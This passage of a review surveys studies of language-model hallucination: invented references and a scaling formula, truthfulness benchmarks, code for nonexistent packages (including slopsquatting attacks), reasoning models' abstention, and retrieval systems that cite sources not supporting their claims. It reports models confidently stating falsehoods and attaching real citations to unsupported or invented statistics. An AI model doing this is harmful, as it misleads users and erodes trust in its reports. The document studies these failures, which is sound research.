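Chen and colleagues also looked for signs of these errors inside the model. A simple classifier could learn to recognise wrong titles from the model's internal numbers, but it did little better than chance on wrong authors. Classifiers trained on other fields also did little better than chance outside their own field. When the researchers switched off 224 neurons associated with title errors, title accuracy rose from 76% to 83%, but the test used only about 100 references, so chance could explain the gain.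 Amplifying the same neurons fourfold reduced title accuracy to 5%, but it also reduced author accuracy to zero, and they did not amplify random neurons for comparison. The evidence that each field has its own error signal is therefore stronger than the evidence that specific neurons cause the errors.

### A test of 38 models on 24 topics

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) studied model size and topic together. (This is a different group from Smith, Greaves and Panch, who recommended the word "confabulation".) They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and received 8,913. The topics formed six groups, each running from broad to narrow. The education group, for example, was education, girls' education, school dropout, and school dropout prevention in rural areas. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, lists 5.9 million works on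 the first of these and 32 on the last. Smith and colleagues could not inspect the models' training text, so they used these counts as a stand-in for how often each topic appears in it.

A service called SourceVerify searched OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and DOI registries for each reference and compared five fields. The title and identifier each have a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and venue 0.15 each. A matching field scores 1, a contradicted one −1 and an unconfirmed one 0, with partial credit for abbreviated or incomplete matches. The authenticity score is the weighted average over the fields present, or zero if that average is negative. Another language model, Kimi K2, then judged the work's relevance to the topic. The reference's quality is its authenticity score multiplied by 1 if the work was relevant, 0.5 if partly relevant and 0 if irrelevant.

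A reference with the right title, authors and venue but the wrong year and no identifier has an authenticity score of (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15)/0.75, or 0.60. If the work is only partly relevant, the reference's quality score is 0.30.

Human reviewers checked 288 references and agreed with SourceVerify in 94.4% of their ratings. In all 17 disagreements, the service had failed to confirm a real work, and the reference contained at least one mistake. The service never accepted an invented work as real in this sample, so its errors would overstate how often models invent references.

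### The formula and its three regimes

Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to 16 of the models, which had 1 to 405 billion parameters and had produced 3,661 of the references. All 16 were "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. P has to be in billions, because the full parameter count would give almost exactly 1 for every topic, whether the model had one billion parameters or 405 billion. With P = 405, the formula gives a plausible 0.81 for climate change, which has 1.2 million works.

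In the lowest part of the curve, which Smith and colleagues call the floor, models mostly fill in templates. SourceVerify could confirm only 22 of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B. On political science, that model listed nine works, eight of which were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971) with a different year each time. Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

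In the middle, or ramp, models recall more real works as they grow, but often get some of the details wrong. SourceVerify fully verified 30% of the references from the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 63% from the 70-billion model and 72% from the 405-billion model. The share it could not verify at all fell from 42% to 18% and then 13%. The rest were in intermediate categories, which include real papers with incorrect bibliographic details.

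The evidence for a ceiling at the top of the curve is weaker. Smith and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, reached 0.85. But these scores include relevance. On authenticity alone, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.92 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.89, so at least part of the apparent ceiling comes from real works that did not quite fit the topic.

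### What the formula implies for rare topics

The formula gives the following qualities for two of the topics.

| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Rural dropout prevention (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 |

The last row lies outside the range of the fit, but it allows a rough check of the formula. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention, so the prediction was about right for the common topic and too high for the rare one.

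Two models have the same predicted quality when the expressions inside σ are equal. Moving from a topic with 1.2 million works to one with 32 lowers the topic term by 0.46 × log₁₀(1,200,000/32), or 2.10. To make up for that, log₁₀P has to rise by 2.10/1.48, or 1.42, so the model needs about 26 times as many parameters. Doubling the parameters makes up for having about a ninth as many works on a topic.

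Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach a quality of 0.90 on the rarest topic. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, a difference too large for rounding to explain. Both figures extrapolate to models at least 80 times larger than any in the fit. Changing the coefficient 1.48 by its standard error of 0.09 in either direction, with the others fixed, changes the 33 trillion to 18 or 66 trillion. The conclusion that rare topics need far larger models is more reliable than any specific parameter count.

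### Why storage might be the cause

As explained earlier, a model of any size cannot work out an arbitrary fact that is missing from its training text. Size does matter for facts that the text contains, because the model stores them in its parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this storage capacity by training models on invented biographies, whose information content they could calculate. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times during training stored about 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range of sizes and designs. With 100 exposures, the figure fell to about 1 bit. Each birthday was one of 67,200 possible dates, or about 16 bits, so storing it took the equivalent of about 8 parameters with 1,000 exposures and 16 with 100.

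Other text competes with facts for a model's storage capacity. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the junk reduced it by a factor of only 1.3. Mixing facts with other text, as on the web, therefore reduces the storage of rare facts most.

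Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found a similar dependence on frequency in real training text. They counted the documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. They then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters from scratch without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many such documents, which is good evidence that frequency causes the difference.

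Kandpal and colleagues also extrapolated the trend across BLOOM models of different sizes. They calculated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. (They give the figure as one quadrillion in their introduction, a thousandth of that.) The estimate is at least 20,000 times the one for rural dropout prevention. The two tasks differ, but the gap also shows how unreliable such extrapolations are.

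Smith and colleagues propose a mechanism that connects frequency with size. A model represents concepts as directions in its lists of numbers. A list of 2,304 numbers, as in Gemma 2 2B, can hold only 2,304 directions at right angles to each other. If a model represents more concepts than that, some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Recalling one concept then also brings up a little of many others. Two random directions in a list of N numbers typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 1/48 for Gemma.

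On this account, a model recalls a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference from other facts. Frequent mention in training strengthens the signal, and the extra room in a larger model weakens the interference. If both follow power laws, their logarithms add up, as they do inside σ. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the power laws separately and that they chose σ for convenience rather than deriving it. The formula is therefore consistent with the superposition account but doesn't rule out others. A simpler account, in which the model stores the most frequent facts first until it runs out of room, would also predict that size and frequency both help.

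Mixture-of-experts models help test whether storage matters more than computation, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that dense models of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much as mixture-of-experts models that used 8.8% of their parameters at a time. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested many models on obscure facts, such as the year an institution was founded. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while the number used for each token explained 41%. Both results suggest that a model's knowledge of facts depends more on its storage capacity than on how much computation it does for each token.

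### How far to trust the formula

The formula explains about 60% of the variation in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size accounts for 42 percentage points of that and topic for 18. Smith and colleagues report that this rises to 74–94% within single model families, but those fits use only three to six models each and relate a model's average score to its size. Averaging removes the differences between topics, so the higher figures don't show that the full formula works better within a family.

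Much of the remaining variation comes from how developers trained the models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, which is the same size, scored only 0.05. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61, while the larger Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, scored 0.36. Nobody varied size or topic frequency while holding the rest of the training constant, so the formula describes a correlation.

The number of works on a topic is also an ambiguous measure, because it stands for frequency in training text but also determines how many correct answers exist. A model asked for ten references on climate change can give the ten it has memorised best out of more than a million works. On rural dropout prevention, ten references are almost a third of everything that OpenAlex lists. The second task would be harder even for a model that had memorised every work equally well. Smith and colleagues recognise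 that their count mixes frequency with the number of correct answers, and the fit cannot separate them.

Citation counts also support the role of frequency. The works that Llama 3.1 8B correctly recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B, so the larger model recalled less famous papers. But those medians pool all the topics, and some of the drop may come from the larger model getting more references right on narrow topics, where papers have fewer citations.

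*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 40 areas of computer science and also found large differences between subjects. The average share of invented references ranged from 29% for language processing to 80% for digital libraries. It rose with the stated year of publication, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025, a year the models' training text can barely have covered. The rates for individual models are hard to reconcile with the scores above. For example, *GhostCite* classed 51% of GPT-5's references as invented, but GPT-5 scored 0.88 for authenticity in the 24-topic test. The subjects, prompts and checks all differed, so neither figure is a general error rate for the model.

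Li found that models' recall of facts other than scholarly references depends on size in a similar way. Across 93 models with published parameter counts, the logarithm of size explained 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, within the precision of the test. This is some evidence that better training methods have not reduced the number of parameters needed to store obscure facts. The 91% is probably too high, though, because Li discarded questions that a weaker reference model had answered correctly and a stronger one had not, which favours a smooth rise in scores with capability.

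Matthew Smith, the lead author of *Predictable Confabulations*, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. His four co-authors carried out the human checks reported above without using his ratings. The team released the scored references for the open models, so others can repeat that analysis, but published only total scores for the closed models, including GPT-5 and Claude.

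## What larger models get right and what they still get wrong

Larger models recall more real references and answer more factual questions correctly. But two studies, from 2021 and 2024, found that greater size could make some errors more common.

### Two studies in which larger models did worse

In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a myth or false belief. For example, when asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, GPT-3 replied that it can help. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million.

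Lin and her co-authors suggested that larger models do worse because they better imitate their training text, including the false things people often write. When the researchers turned the questions into ordinary trivia of the same form, larger models did better. The scoring also helped small models, because they gave more uninformative replies, and any reply that asserted nothing false counted as truthful, even "I have no comment".

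The trend did not last. In 2022 DeepMind compared two of its models on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Gopher had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had only 70 billion but had trained on more than four times as much text, using about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla got 43.6% right and Gopher 29.5%, so extra text helped more here than extra parameters. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions and most of its improvement came from post-training. Later scores are harder to interpret because the questions and answers have been public since 2021, and models may have trained on them.

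In the 2024 *Nature* study, Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information, and classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Larger models with more post-training were correct more often, but when they were not correct, they usually gave a wrong answer, whereas earlier models often gave none. Many of those earlier non-answers were not admissions of ignorance, since a base model may produce text that doesn't address the question. Size and post-training also increased together in much of the comparison, so the study can't show how much of the change came from size alone.

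### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience, the source of the three measures defined at the start, distinguishes models that know more from models that guess less. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. Jackson and colleagues used a program built on GPT-5 to write the questions from official documents and other authoritative publications, and to revise unclear ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program specified that the Privy Council decided the case in 2020. It discarded a question about when a page of Python documentation was last edited, because knowing Python would not help answer it.

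Models answer without search or other tools, and another model grades them. The grading instructions treat a hedged guess as an abstention. In one example, a model asked who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy replies that it does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reply counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by expressing doubt about its guesses, which seems fair, since a reader would know to check them.

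In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which it says has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Most models score lower as a result, and scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

### A year of results

The original version allows a comparison over ten months. The November 2025 figures below come from Jackson and colleagues, and the September 2026 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The share of questions answered wrongly and two of the net scores (correct answers minus wrong ones, in percentage points) are calculated from the other figures.

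| Model | Date | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Answered wrongly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63% | 51% | 19% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 50% | 15% | 8% | 42 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score when the test came out, at 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with 13, mostly through accuracy. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini's accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than that of Grok 4, the previous leader on that measure. That puts Gemini's accuracy at about 53%, so it must have answered about 40% of the questions wrongly.

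GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon reached almost the same net score, but Astra answered many more questions correctly and Argon gave fewer than half as many wrong answers. With no penalty for errors, Astra would lead by 13 points. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the penalty that matches a confidence threshold of 75%, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6. The two would tie at a penalty of about 1.1 points. These figures assume that both models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty, which they might not if the prompt stated it. Argon's accuracy was 5 points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier Google model, so greater knowledge does not explain its low hallucination rate.

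Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered wrongly, so Fable 5.2 answers about 12% wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it fails to get right, is about 57%. Claude 4.1 Opus had a lower rate of 48% a year earlier, but it answered 31% of all questions wrongly. Leaving out partly correct answers, about 46% of the answers Opus gave were wrong, compared with 13% for Fable 5.2. The tests differ, but the newer one leaves out many easy questions, so the change is unlikely to explain the improvement.

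Fable 5.2 therefore answers questions much more reliably than its predecessor, but it is slightly more likely to make up an answer when it lacks the correct one. A user who asks only about obscure things will mostly be affected by the second change.

Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% on the revised test. Its accuracy must be below about 66%, because otherwise its net score would be in the top three, which all belong to versions of Fable 5.2. So Argon leaves about a third or more of the questions without a fully correct answer, but it answers at most 4% of the whole test wrongly. Its share of wrong answers is at most about a third of Fable's.

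LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, with only 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small can store few of the facts in the test, so it has to abstain from most of the questions to keep its rate that low. A small model can learn to abstain, but one that answers so rarely is of little use.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns more. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all ones from which it now abstains. Its wrong answers would stay at 12% of all questions, but the share it doesn't answer correctly would fall from 21% to 20%, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. This affects the Intelligence Index, a prominent ranking in which Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy a weight of 10% and non-hallucination (1 minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. Fable would gain 0.10 points from accuracy and lose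 0.14 from the hallucination rate, so its overall score would fall slightly. Kalai and colleagues wanted popular tests to stop rewarding guesses, and this index partly meets that goal, but subtracting wrong answers from correct ones would avoid the anomaly.

### What parameter count predicts

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so the results above can't isolate the effect of size. Jackson and colleagues plotted results against parameter count for models with public weights. Accuracy clearly rose with size, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall, and size alone did not predict the net score.

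Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2, a Chinese model that answered more questions correctly, because Llama's hallucination rate was only 51%. Two NVIDIA models, with 9 and 49 billion parameters, also beat models of similar or larger size. We would expect this if parameter count mainly determines how many facts a model can store and post-training mainly determines what it does when it lacks one. The training method of He and colleagues supports the claim about post-training, since it changed how often a model abstained without changing its size.

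Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so these comparisons don't cover requests that users may make for things that do not exist.

### Requests that nobody could meet

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 models with public weights 270 programming requests that no correct program could satisfy. Some requests contradicted a theorem or themselves. For example, one asked for an exact count of the different items in a stream of data, however many there were, using a fixed amount of memory. Others asked the model to use something plausible but invented, such as a package (ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry) that nobody had published. The researchers also included 91 similar requests that could be met, to catch models that refuse everything.

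The models wrote baseless code for 54% of the impossible requests and declined 31%. Most of the remaining responses were acceptable in another way, for example because the model corrected a misspelled name. The models wrongly declined only one of 1,547 requests that could be met. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

The effect of size depended on the kind of request. The table gives the share of requests for which models wrote baseless code.

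| Parameters | Models | Impossible in theory | Plausible invented names | Invented JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The last column is a subset of the one before it. The link with size was strong for theoretical impossibilities, with a rank correlation of −0.71. For invented names it was −0.47, weak enough that chance could explain it. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model at 671 billion parameters, accepted all 22 invented JavaScript and Rust packages. When a user asked for help with one of these, "dotenv-vault-lite", it supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. In total, 16 of the 17 models responded as if the package existed.

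A likely reason for the difference is that textbooks and web pages often state famous impossibility results, whereas hardly anyone writes that a particular package does not exist. To recognise an invented name, a model would have to have learned nearly all the real ones or treat unfamiliar names as suspect, but real registries contain many obscure packages with names much like the invented ones. The models did better when the flaw was visible, writing baseless code for only 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, compared with 94% of those with a well-formed but invented JavaScript package.

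The comparison between size groups has two weaknesses. Dasu and colleagues ran the models with up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form, which may have made them worse. The smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the largest from 2025 and 2026, so newer training methods could account for some of the improvement. Comparisons within a model family avoid part of this problem, but they give mixed results. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote baseless code for 69% of requests at 7 billion parameters and 37% at 32 billion, and both versions date from 2024 and ran compressed. OpenAI's gpt-oss wrote baseless code for 46% of requests at both 21 and 117 billion parameters. The larger version did slightly better on theory (26% against 30%) but no better on invented names (80% against 79%).

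Dasu and colleagues call the gpt-oss pair the cleanest comparison because the two models share a training recipe. The comparison is less clean than this suggests because both are mixture-of-experts models. The larger has more than five times as many parameters in total but uses only 1.4 times as many for each token. If spotting a contradiction depends on computation per token, we should not expect the pair to differ much. The Qwen models use all their parameters for every token, so they differ in both total size and computation per token.

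Models also wrote baseless code more often when a request was phrased as an example for internal documentation (64%) than when it was phrased as a learner's or a casual question (about 43%). Each request appeared in only one wording, so some of that gap may come from the requests themselves. In about a fifth of the failures, the model warned that something might not exist or might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues count these as hallucinations, though the warning would still help a careful reader.

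Invented packages are also a security risk, because an attacker can register the name and publish harmful code under it, which researchers call slopsquatting. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent names without being prompted to. In 576,000 samples of code, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. When they repeated some of the prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time, so an attacker could predict which names were worth registering. The rates of invention are much lower than the rates in the table because Dasu and colleagues put the false name in the request, which tests whether a model notices an invented name rather than how often it produces one.

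### Reasoning before the answer

The intermediate reasoning that many recent models write before they answer has a mixed effect on factual errors.

OpenAI's April 2025 results for o3 and o4-mini on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, drew attention because they seemed to show reasoning models getting worse. The last column below shows the remainder after subtracting the other two.

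| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI called the middle column the hallucination rate, but it appears to be a share of all questions. Under AA-Omniscience's definition, the rates would be about 30%, 80% and 75%. OpenAI attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, and therefore more right ones and more wrong ones. It expected o4-mini to do worse because it is smaller and knows less. Reasoning alone cannot explain the rise, since o1 also reasons before it answers. The figures show that o3 was much more willing to answer, but not which part of its training caused this.

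*AbstentionBench* (Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, using 20 datasets that include many unanswerable questions. Training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer, even in mathematics and science, where such training usually helps. Using larger models made little difference. A plausible cause is that reasoning training mostly uses problems with a definite solution and rewards the model for finding it, so the model is rarely trained to recognise when there isn't one.

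The problem is worse in some reasoning models than in others. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5, when reasoning, made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 in long answers, both with and without access to the web. But three months later, GPT-5 still answered about half the questions in AA-Omniscience incorrectly. A long answer lets a model choose which facts to mention, whereas a short question about one obscure fact forces it to guess or abstain.

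More reasoning also seems to help little once a model reasons at length. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.2 at several reasoning settings. Between "high" and "max", its accuracy rose from 77% to 79% and its net score from 64 to 67, while its share of wrong answers stayed at 12% to 13%. Working through a problem can help a model count letters or notice a contradiction, but it can't produce a date that the model never stored.

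On the programming requests, some reasoning models did well and others did badly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, wrote baseless code for 68% of the requests, while Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the same size but does not reason first, did so for 37%. Qwen2.5-Coder also had specialised training in code, so reasoning is not the only difference between them. MiniMax-M3, another reasoning model, had the lowest rate, at 23%, and was the only large model to accept fewer than half of the plausible invented names (31%).

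That caution sometimes left the user without an answer. On 28 of the 361 requests, including eight that could be met, MiniMax-M3 was still reasoning when it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. With a limit of 131,072 tokens, it finished 23 of the 28 but again ran out before answering the other five.

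## What search and retrieval change

A search can supply a fact that the model never stored, which more reasoning can't do. In retrieval, a program fetches documents and adds their text to the prompt before the model answers. The major assistants now do this routinely and link to the pages they found. But retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model can still answer from memory, and the answer looks the same to a reader either way.

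### From question to citation

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, describe a case in which a model's search worked but its answer was wrong. In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest version of an OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched PayPal's website for his name and "CEO", received 18 results and opened none of them. It then confirmed the claim, citing an old article on the company's site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

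A model can first go wrong in deciding whether to search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. GPT-5.3 searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A model that skips a necessary search must rely on its memory, but searching doesn't always help. On the prompts for which each model chose to search, web access raised GPT-5.3's average factual accuracy score from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5 but lowered Claude's from 3.41 to 3.29.

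The model then turns the prompt into one or more queries. Most prompts in the study had more than 20 words and most queries had fewer than 15, so a query can omit a condition that matters. A query can also presuppose the answer. Luna's query contained Chriss's name, which favours pages that mention him over pages about his successor.

The search engine may not return the right page. ChatGPT's search returned about 14 results per query and DeepSeek's about 5. Reddit and YouTube were among the most common sources for ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared in Claude's results.

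Next, the system selects the text the model will read. It usually splits a fixed collection of documents into chunks, represents each chunk as a list of numbers and retrieves the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's, as *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* explains. A chunk can leave out a date or an exception that appears elsewhere in the document. On the web, the model first receives short snippets and must choose which pages to open.

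Walters and colleagues tested this step with 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as which club a footballer plays for. Luna answered from snippets alone in 54% of its searches. The researchers then gave seven model configurations identical search results. Answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model had opened no page, and 1.3% of the time when it cited a page it had opened. Some of that gap may come from differences between the models, since the weakest one skipped pages most often. In a more direct test with 50 claims about sport, Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 outdated claims when it had to find the page itself and none when the page was already in the prompt.

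Having the right page in the prompt doesn't guarantee a right answer. Qwen3 8B still accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims when given the right page. In a related test, the model's internal scores were often higher for a player's new club at first, but the old club scored higher in the last few layers. Because the prompts stated the old club as a fact, that shift may have come from the prompt rather than the model's memory.

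*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports a 2026 finding by van Dort and Heuss that a model's decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A model can therefore write a sentence from memory and link it to a page on the same subject.

If the search finds nothing useful, the model should say so, but Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess.

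### From invented sources to misreported ones

After a search, a model can cite a work by copying its address instead of recalling every detail of it from memory. Amani and colleagues found that about 95% or more of the links in real conversations came from the search results, and only 1–2% seemed to be invented.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found higher rates of invented links, 3–13%, in ten older systems. They counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of the page. Gaps in the archive raise these rates, because a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as invented. Rao and colleagues nevertheless give the gaps as one reason for calling the rates lower bounds.

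Reporting a source correctly is harder than copying its identifier, because the model has to find the relevant passage and restate it without adding anything. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on biomedical research questions, examined 4,649 citations whose identifiers led to real works. A judge model found that 37.4% of the works supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% were the wrong paper. A second judge found that 10.6% were the wrong paper.

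Retrieval clearly reduced fabricated citations but did much less to reduce the misreporting of real works. These results don't show that retrieval made misreporting more common. Only a real work can be misreported, so the problem becomes visible only once most citations are real.

### Legal, medical and news assistants

Among sellers of legal research tools, LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters wrote that retrieval avoids hallucinations. Magesh and Surani (2024) tested these claims in a preregistered study, *Hallucination-Free?*. Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, hallucinated more often.

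In 2025, Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup, an automated test of whether the sources cited in medical responses support the statements attached to them. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reports that between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported. Even with web search, GPT-4o's sources failed to support about 30% of individual statements. The figure for whole responses is so high partly because one unsupported statement is enough to fail a response. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, 83% of responses with five statements would contain at least one unsupported statement.

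Sometimes the evidence exists but the model quotes the wrong part of it. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to support clinical claims with exact quotations. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 37.1% of its claims. The figure rose to 85.1% when a judge model could also look for missing evidence in the sections Claude had read. A doctor checking only the quotations would reject many claims that the source supports.

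*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the broadest study, covers answers to questions about the news. It comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and builds on earlier work by the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sourcing, including missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major problems with accuracy.

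Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The overall 45% therefore depends heavily on how one product performed in 2025. The EBU and BBC report improvements since the BBC's first study but warn that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, EBU members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

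### Agents that write cited reports

A research agent searches many times and combines what it finds into a long report. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models in this role. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported the attached claims only between 39% of the time, for GPT-5 Mini, and 77%, for Claude Opus 4.5.

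Those last figures may be too low. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any it wasn't meant to support. The judge of relevance read only the first 5,000 characters of each page, which are usually enough to identify its topic. If the judge of factual support read the same extract, it would have missed evidence further down.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, an agent could make. The table shows the share of citations that supported the claims they were cited for.

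| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

More searching did not make the citations more reliable. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, but longer research may also lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

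In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source systems in which several models pass material to one another, and traced such errors to the step where they began. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a searcher extracts snippets and summaries from web pages, a researcher turns them into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. Only 3.8% of the snippets misrepresented their page, but 70.8% of the sampled sentences in the researcher's notes contained an error in the content or the citation.

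Even so, 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator, whose error rate was 31%. Its mistakes go straight into the report, whereas much of the researcher's work never reaches it. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation errors, in which its material supported the sentence but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the material itself had no source. By contrast, 95% of the errors in TrajectoryKit, which uses a smaller model throughout, were unsupported content. It often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source that didn't contain it.

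Two simple changes to AI-Q each seemed to raise the share of claims supported by their citations, from about 65% to 70%. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain either gain.

### Larger models and their memory

Parameter count may affect how much a model uses what it retrieves. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured this use by changing a fact in the retrieved passages. Suppose the passages state that a bridge opened in 1932. The researchers change the year to 1961 everywhere and ask again. A model that still answers 1932 has used its memory instead of the passages.

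In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 8.2% at 7 billion and 13.3% at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B reached 15.7%, so size is not the only influence. The rate also depends on how far the researchers moved the date. For the 7-billion model, it was 4.6% when the date moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years.

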